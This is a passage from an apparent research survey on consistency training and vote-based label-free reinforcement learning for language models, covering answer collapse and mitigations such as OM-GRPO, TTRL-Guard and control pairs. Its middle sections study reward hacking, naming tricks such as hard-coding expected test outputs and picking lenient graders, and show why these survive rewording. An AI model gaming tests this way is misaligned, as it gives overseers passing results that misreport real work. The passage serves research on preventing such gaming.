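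Gupta and colleagues also examined a small group of attention heads through which the hint affects the answer. Resetting these heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the errors that hints still caused after training. Training therefore weakened the hint's effect but did not remove the mechanism behind it.

### Fixed and moving labels

BCT's stored targets, like a frozen teacher's labels, break the feedback loop that leads a model to give the same answer to every question. If the model began to answer A to everything, its loss would rise on every question whose stored answer is B, C or D. Unlike GRPO, BCT would still push the model back toward the stored answers after its own answers had become unanimous.

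Methods without a stored answer are more vulnerable to reward hacking. After RMCT, Gemma answered D to 54 per cent of questions without hints. A model that always answers D satisfies rate matching perfectly, because hints never change its answer. It also appears to resist any wrong hint that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this preference, RMCT lost most of its apparent advantage on Gemma in the setting where the hint followed the options. Llama showed no comparable problem, so the objective risks this drift but doesn't always cause it.

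As with a frozen teacher, the starting model's errors stay in the labels no matter how much the model improves during training.

Stored answers also become outdated when a trainer reuses them for a newer model. Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers that the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo had given to the clean questions. The newer model's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent, compared with 89.1 when it trained on its own fresh answers. The jailbreak results were less clear, because training on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, only one generation older, left the model more willing to answer harmless requests than BCT did. The age of the answers probably matters less than how much weaker their source is than the current model.

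A trainer can refresh the labels between rounds, but this partly restores the loop. Lang and colleagues relabelled their data in every round. On CB, a small dataset about whether a speaker is committed to a claim, the labels that DeBERTa selected after the first round were 98 per cent accurate. T0's trainable prompt then overfitted to only 112 examples, its next labels were worse, and the two classifiers eventually made almost identical predictions.

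### Models that already hack

Most tests of these methods concern sycophancy, jailbreaks or changes of persona. Africa and Mani (2026) tested reward hacking directly in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open-weight models on examples of bad behaviour, then measured that behaviour before and after consistency training. The hacking examples taught five tricks, including hard-coding the expected test outputs and choosing a lenient grader.

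| Training method | Change in reward hacking | Runs with less hacking | Change in sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 points | 20 of 20 | +18.8 points |
| BCT | −48.5 points | 19 of 20 | +10.0 points |
| Self-training on single answers | −7.1 points | 14 of 20 | −0.7 points |

The reductions in hacking were large and appeared in nearly every run. Sycophancy increased, though the increase under BCT was not statistically significant. These increases contrast with the results of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually answered clean prompts well. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic on clean prompts, so BCT and ACT reproduced that sycophancy.

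Self-training, which fine-tunes a model on its own answers without comparing prompts, also reduced hacking somewhat. Part of the improvement may therefore come from further fine-tuning rather than from consistency.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviour that changes under perturbation and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. As evidence that hacking is less stable, they report that an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much in their hacking-related outputs as in their sycophantic ones. However, this comparison between two models does not measure how one model responds to a reworded prompt. In exploratory runs with 70B models, methods that fine-tune on selected or revised outputs increased hacking, but those runs did not include BCT or ACT.

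The experiment also leaves out the usual cause of reward hacking, a faulty grader. The models learned to hack from examples, and no such grader rewarded them during the consistency training. The experiment shows that BCT and ACT can weaken an existing tendency to hack in models of up to 20 billion parameters. No study yet seems to have let a model discover an exploit during reinforcement learning and compared the results with and without consistency training.

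### A faulty grader under every wording

Paraphrases are unlikely to help much in such a test. Suppose a coding task has three visible tests, and a program that stores the three expected outputs passes them all. Rewording the task leaves the tests unchanged, so the trick works equally well under every wording. If the model uses it every time, its behaviour is already consistent, so a consistency loss does not penalise it.

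Adding a consistency bonus to the grader's reward does not help either. Suppose the trick always earns 1, honest attempts earn 0.6 on average because some fail, and behaving the same way under both wordings earns a bonus b.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Trick under both wordings | 1 + b |
| Honest attempt under both wordings | 0.6 + b |
| Trick under one wording only | 0.8 |

The bonus discourages using the trick under only one wording, but it adds the same amount to the other two rows. Using the trick under both wordings therefore stays 0.4 ahead of using it under neither, however large b is. If the model has found the trick under only one wording, the bonus increases the reward for using it under the other as well.

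Training on answers to a clean version of the prompt can help only if the model does not already cheat on that version. A trainer could leave the tests out of the clean prompt, collect honest solutions and train the model to give them when the tests are visible. Irpan and colleagues describe BCT as a form of *recontextualization*, which pairs responses from a prompt that encourages good behaviour with a prompt that invites bad behaviour. They cite a 2025 paper by Azarbal and colleagues. According to its title, recontextualization mitigates specification gaming, another name for exploiting a flawed objective. If reinforcement learning with the same tests continues afterwards, the grader will again reward cheating more than honest solutions.

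## Additions that stop a constant answer from being rewarded

Cross-view voting cannot penalise a constant answer, because that answer wins the vote on both wordings. Yang and colleagues note that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence, and agreement between two wordings provides very little such evidence. A safeguard has to change what the update reinforces, use evidence from outside the vote, or compare questions whose answers should differ.

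### Training the reasoning but not the answer

Ye and colleagues' method, Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), keeps the vote but leaves the tokens inside the final answer box out of the training loss. A positive advantage then makes a rollout's reasoning more probable but does not directly raise the probability of the number in the box.

Their explanation for the constant answer starts with the model's last layer. They write the score of answer k on question x as

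ℓ_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k

where h(x) is the model's internal state just before the answer, and all questions share the parameters w_k and b_k. When k wins a vote, GRPO raises b_k, which makes k more probable on every question. The KL penalty does little to stop this. It adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens costs much less than changing hundreds of reasoning tokens.

The measurements fit this account. Under single-view voting, divergence from the starting model rose sharply on answer tokens but slowly on reasoning tokens. When the answer tokens were given less weight instead of being removed, training stayed stable at a quarter of the normal weight, declined gradually at half and collapsed quickly at three-quarters.

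OM-GRPO also refines the vote. Each rollout's reward is the share of votes for its answer, plus a point for a readable answer. To get more votes, the model reads pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each pair, which increases the number of votes from eight to 64. The time per training step rose from 38 to 59 seconds, mostly because of these extra answers.

The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks after training on the 7,500 MATH problems.

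| Model | Single-view voting | Co-rewarding-I | OM-GRPO without the mask | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.64 | 34.74 | 34.20 | 35.19 | 35.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.92 | 30.48 | 30.68 | 31.21 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.42 | 41.25 | 42.15 | 43.25 | 43.90 |

Removing the mask lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.1 points, and the collapse returned. The scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint, and these runs collapsed late, so the gaps between methods were larger at the end of training than the table shows.

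These results are also an independent test of paraphrase voting. Co-rewarding-I clearly beat single-view voting with one model and scored slightly lower with the other two. Ye and colleagues then extended training to ten passes through MATH, or about 590 steps. Single-view voting collapsed to near-zero accuracy with high agreement. Co-rewarding-I also degenerated, but its outputs became increasingly random. This is evidence that the stable MATH runs Zhang and colleagues reported, which had ended by step 220, were too short to show a failure.

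OM-GRPO stayed close to the run with true answers throughout. It processed about 75,000 questions, counting repeats, more than He and colleagues' best-tuned single-view run did, although that run used harder problems. With the larger Qwen3-14B-Base, single-view voting peaked at 79.8 per cent on the validation problems and ended at 75.1, while OM-GRPO ended at 80.3.

Ye and colleagues present a proof that masking prevents the constant answer, but it has a gap. A model often states its answer in a sentence just before the box, and training still reinforces that sentence. They argue that making the reasoning uniform would incur a large KL penalty because reasoning is long, but "so the answer is 1" is only a few tokens. The experiments show no sign of this shortcut, though a model might still learn it in a longer run.

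The mask also leaves the labels unchanged, so reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer still earns a reward. Ye and colleagues used Co-rewarding-I only as a baseline and did not combine it with the mask. The two are compatible because Co-rewarding-I changes the labels, while the mask changes which tokens receive the training signal.

### Checking answers by running code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence from a Python interpreter. A language model turns each rollout's reasoning into a short program, and the rollout passes if the program's output matches its final answer. Each rollout that passes counts as ω votes for its answer, where ω is a fixed number of at least 1, and every other rollout counts as one vote. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

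In the earlier example, five rollouts ended in 12 and three ended in the correct answer, 15. If only the three correct ones pass, 15 wins whenever 3ω exceeds 5. With ω = 2, it wins by six votes to five.

The check could also catch a rollout whose reasoning leads to 142 but whose box contains 0. However, unverified rollouts still count in the vote, so 0 wins if all eight rollouts end in 0, even if none of them passes. A trainer could prevent this by labeling a question only if at least one rollout passes.

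A shared misconception is harder to catch because the program is based on the rollout's own reasoning. In the cyclist problem, the wrong calculation (30 + 60) ÷ 2 does equal 45, so a rollout that makes this mistake may pass.

Across five models, the weighted vote raised average accuracy on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500 by 1.5 to 2.9 points over single-view voting. The largest gain on a single benchmark was on AIME 2024, from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent. The models trained on the test questions themselves, at most 500 at a time, so the results show that code checks improve the labels but are weaker evidence about collapse on large datasets. The method uses one wording per question. With two wordings, the label for each could come from the weighted vote on the other.

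An outside judge is not enough by itself. Ye and colleagues tried three process reward models, networks that score the steps of a solution, and all three runs collapsed within 40 steps. These models estimate how good the reasoning is, whereas an interpreter calculates a result.

He and colleagues tested whether a model can act as its own judge when checking is easier than solving. In the Countdown task, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 36, one solution is (5 + 7) × 3. The numbers and target change from problem to problem, so a constant answer cannot solve many of them. The model wrote solutions to 4,000 training problems and judged each one correct or incorrect, and its verdict served as the reward.

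Both Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base reached higher validation accuracy this way than with the trajectory-level entropy reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judgement. They then recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model improved from above 60 to above 80 per cent.

The experiment also used a program that evaluates each expression exactly, but its role is unclear from the paper. If the program had supplied the training reward, the reward would always have been correct, but its accuracy settled somewhere above 50 per cent. The program was therefore probably used only to measure progress and to supply true rewards for the comparison run. Either way, Countdown is a favourable case, because most mathematics problems have no check this simple. He and colleagues did not combine self-verification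 with paraphrases.

### Watching for correct answers that disappear

A different approach is to protect correct answers before the vote eliminates them. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions during single-view voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on about 60 per cent of the MATH-500 questions and learned to solve fewer than 1 per cent. This decline did not show in average accuracy because the model became more reliable on questions it could already solve.

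The warning signal is the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps in which a question's pseudo-label changed. It can be calculated without an answer key. On questions that ended badly, the correct answer still appeared in 41.1 per cent of rollouts while labels were changing often, but in only 3.3 per cent after they had settled. The flip rate fell before test accuracy did.

Their method, TTRL-Guard, uses this signal in three ways:

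- It reduces the weight of a question while its label keeps changing.
- It also rewards minority answers that have at least a quarter of the votes, but only while the label is unstable.
- It randomly skips updates on questions whose labels used to change but have now settled on one dominant answer.

Under GRPO, the first measure has no effect if it only multiplies all of a question's rewards by the same factor, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor. TTRL-Guard also multiplies the question's loss by that factor, which makes the update smaller.

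TTRL-Guard reduced the share of degraded questions from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent with the Llama model. It also improved on single-view voting's average accuracy across four benchmarks, from 24.1 to 29.2 per cent with Llama, from 42.3 to 45.5 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6 to 59.7 with Qwen3-4B.

These measures protect only partly against a constant answer, because they treat each question separately. If a label changes once from the right answer to 1 and then stays at 1, its flip rate remains low. If 1 has a quarter of the votes on an unstable question, the second measure rewards it as it would a correct minority answer. Lin and colleagues did not test the method with paraphrases, which would require tracking the labels of both wordings.

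### Buying a few true labels

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, allow training to use an answer key. They first trained three Qwen3 models using majority votes as labels, then repeated the runs without the questions on which the vote was wrong. The first runs improved and then deteriorated, while the second runs stayed stable. Wrong labels were therefore the main cause of the collapse, but removing them all required the true answers.

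With a limited budget, the trainer has to choose which labels to buy. Wang and colleagues measure the value of a true label by how much it would change the advantages:

s = ‖A − Ã‖

Here A is the list of a question's advantages under the true answer, Ã is the list under the vote, and s is the length of the difference between them. The table applies this to eight rollouts where the correct answer is 15 and the vote gives 12.

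| Final answers | Value of the true label, s |
|---|---|
| Five 12s and three 15s | 5.66 |
| Five 12s and three other wrong answers | 2.83 |
| Eight 12s | 0 |

A true label helps most when some rollouts are already correct. It doesn't help once all eight rollouts agree, so the trainer has to obtain labels before the model collapses to a constant answer.

Of the selection rules Wang and colleagues tried, using the true answers to choose the questions with the highest s improved accuracy the most. Training still collapsed under the others, including random selection.

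Random labels can fail even when a constant answer is no longer the best strategy. Suppose they cover 20 per cent of questions and 2.4 per cent of all correct answers are 1. A model that always answers 1 earns an average reward of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.024, or about 0.80, while a model that answers each question consistently and is right 70 per cent of the time earns 0.94. Training may still lead to the constant answer because it follows the updates from each batch rather than comparing final strategies, and votes still determine most of those updates.

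Calculating s requires the true label, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to decide which labels to obtain. The classifiers use features such as the spread of answers, response lengths and the model's internal states. The first predicts whether the vote is right, and the second estimates s for the questions where the vote is probably wrong. They keep the votes that look reliable, obtain true labels for the questions with the highest estimated s, and drop the rest. With true labels for 20 per cent of the questions, this method outperformed single-view voting on mathematical and logical reasoning.

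The method uses votes on a single wording. Paraphrases could help choose which labels to collect, because when the votes on two faithful wordings disagree, at least one must be wrong. They would not help detect a constant answer, because it would be the same for every wording.

### Dataset size and the timing of collapse

A trainer can also limit the number of training problems. In the earlier comparison of dataset sizes by He and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but not with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, every 512-problem run collapsed and no 32-problem run did.

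Repetition does not explain the difference. With 32 problems per step, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, which had 16,384 problems.

A small dataset does not protect every model. Lin and colleagues describe a lasting drop in test accuracy when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained on AMC, a small set of competition problems. Limiting the dataset also helps little if the trainer chose unlabelled questions because they are plentiful.

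On larger datasets, He and colleagues use the timing of the collapse to compare starting models. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the first step at which fewer than 1 per cent of the rewards from single-view voting match those from a true answer key. Across seven models, a later collapse strongly predicted a larger gain from ordinary training with true answers. The models collapsed between steps 14 and 195 under settings chosen to speed up the test. Testing all seven used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on true answers.

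He et al. say that the Model Collapse Step needs no true labels, but its definition compares the model's rewards with rewards based on true labels. Its threshold can also miss a collapse. If a model always answers 1, and 1 is correct for 2.4 per cent of questions, then on average 2.4 per cent of its rewards will be right, which is above the threshold. A label-free version could record when one answer first makes up half of all answers in a batch. The measure helps in choosing a model, but it does not make training safer.

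### Warning signs that need no labels

The most direct sign of a constant answer is that the same answer appears across unrelated questions. Suppose a trainer samples one answer to each of 100 unrelated questions, and 90 of the answers are 0. If 0 is correct for three of the questions, at most 13 answers can be right, counting those three zeros and the ten other answers. For even half the answers to be right, 0 would have to be correct for at least 40 of the questions. The trainer can therefore tell, without solving any of the problems, that most of the answers are almost certainly wrong.

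Measures of agreement can miss this. If the model gives the same 100 answers to the paraphrases, every pair agrees. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, doesn't help either. If the ten other answers are all different, chance agreement is 0.9² + 10 × 0.01², or 0.811. Observed agreement is 1, so

κ = (1 − 0.811) ÷ (1 − 0.811) = 1

The trainer can raise an alarm well before 90 out of 100 answers are 0. If 0 made up 4 per cent of the starting model's answers, more than ten zeros in 100 answers would occur by chance in only about two checks per thousand. Multiple-choice questions need a higher limit because each letter is often correct.

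Three other signs are less specific:

- **Divergence from the starting model.** This jumped when the model trained by Shafayat and colleagues collapsed. In the longer single-view run by Ye and colleagues, it stayed low overall even though accuracy was near zero. Measuring divergence on the answer tokens alone would be more sensitive.
- **Response length.** Some collapsed models write a few tokens and others repeat themselves, so a sudden change in either direction is suspicious. A model that keeps its reasoning and replaces only the final number may show almost no change.
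- **A sudden rise in reward.** In a single-view run by Ye and colleagues, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, where the maximum was probably 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. The share of answers equal to 1 approached 100 per cent. Genuine learning also raises the reward, so the trainer should check the answers before stopping the run.

The check for a common answer would not detect Co-rewarding-I's failure in the ten-pass run, because the outputs became increasingly random rather than concentrating on one number. The trainer also needs to watch for a fall in agreement.

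### Questions whose answers must differ

*Control pairs* could change the reward, while a warning sign can only stop a run. A control pair is a question and a reworded version with one condition changed so that the correct answer must also change. In the earlier problem, a man hired for 20 days ends up with $660, so he must have missed six days. If the total is $750 in the control version, he missed five. The trainer only needs to know that a different total means a different number of missed days, and doesn't need either answer.

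This would supply the term that Co-rewarding-I lacks, one that favours different answers to different questions. One possible reward for a rollout y on the original question is

r(v′, y) − λ · r(c, y)

where v′ is the most common answer to the paraphrase, c is the most common answer to the control version, and λ sets the size of the penalty. As before, r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose five of the eight rollouts on the original end in 1 and three end in the correct answer, 6, while 1 wins the vote on both other versions.

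| Penalty λ | Reward for 1 | Reward for 6 | Advantage of 1 | Advantage of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 |

The penalty must exceed the reward for agreement. With λ = 0.5, answering 1 would earn 0.5 and answering 6 would earn 0, which GRPO would normalise to the same advantages as in the first row. If all eight rollouts ended in 1, no value of λ would help, so the control versions must be part of training from the start. Sampling eight rollouts for each control version would increase the number of responses per question from 16 to 24.

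Control pairs would not catch every shortcut. A model that always copied the final dollar amount would answer 660 to the original and its paraphrase and 750 to the control version, so it would be rewarded for matching on the paraphrase and differing on the control. The misconception about average speeds would usually go undetected too, because averaging different speeds gives different wrong answers.

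The penalty can also punish correct answers. If the model overlooks the changed total and answers 6 to the control version, its correct answer to the original loses reward. To limit this, the trainer could apply the penalty only when the same answer is also unusually common on unrelated questions.

Writing the control versions also requires care, because changing a question doesn't always change its answer. There are four positive multiples of 4 below 20. Changing the limit to 25 makes the answer six, but changing it to 18 leaves the answer at four, so a rewriting model that chose 18 would create a false control pair.

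*DynaCF* (2026) uses a related idea to train reward models. It alters training examples by fixed rules, rather than having a language model rewrite them freely, and uses the altered examples to make the reward model rely less on shortcuts. Its checks require altered mathematics examples to keep their numbers, so they would probably reject a control pair like the one with $660 and $750. Fixed rules could still suit control pairs, because a rule can specify which quantity to change and guarantee that the answer changes with it.
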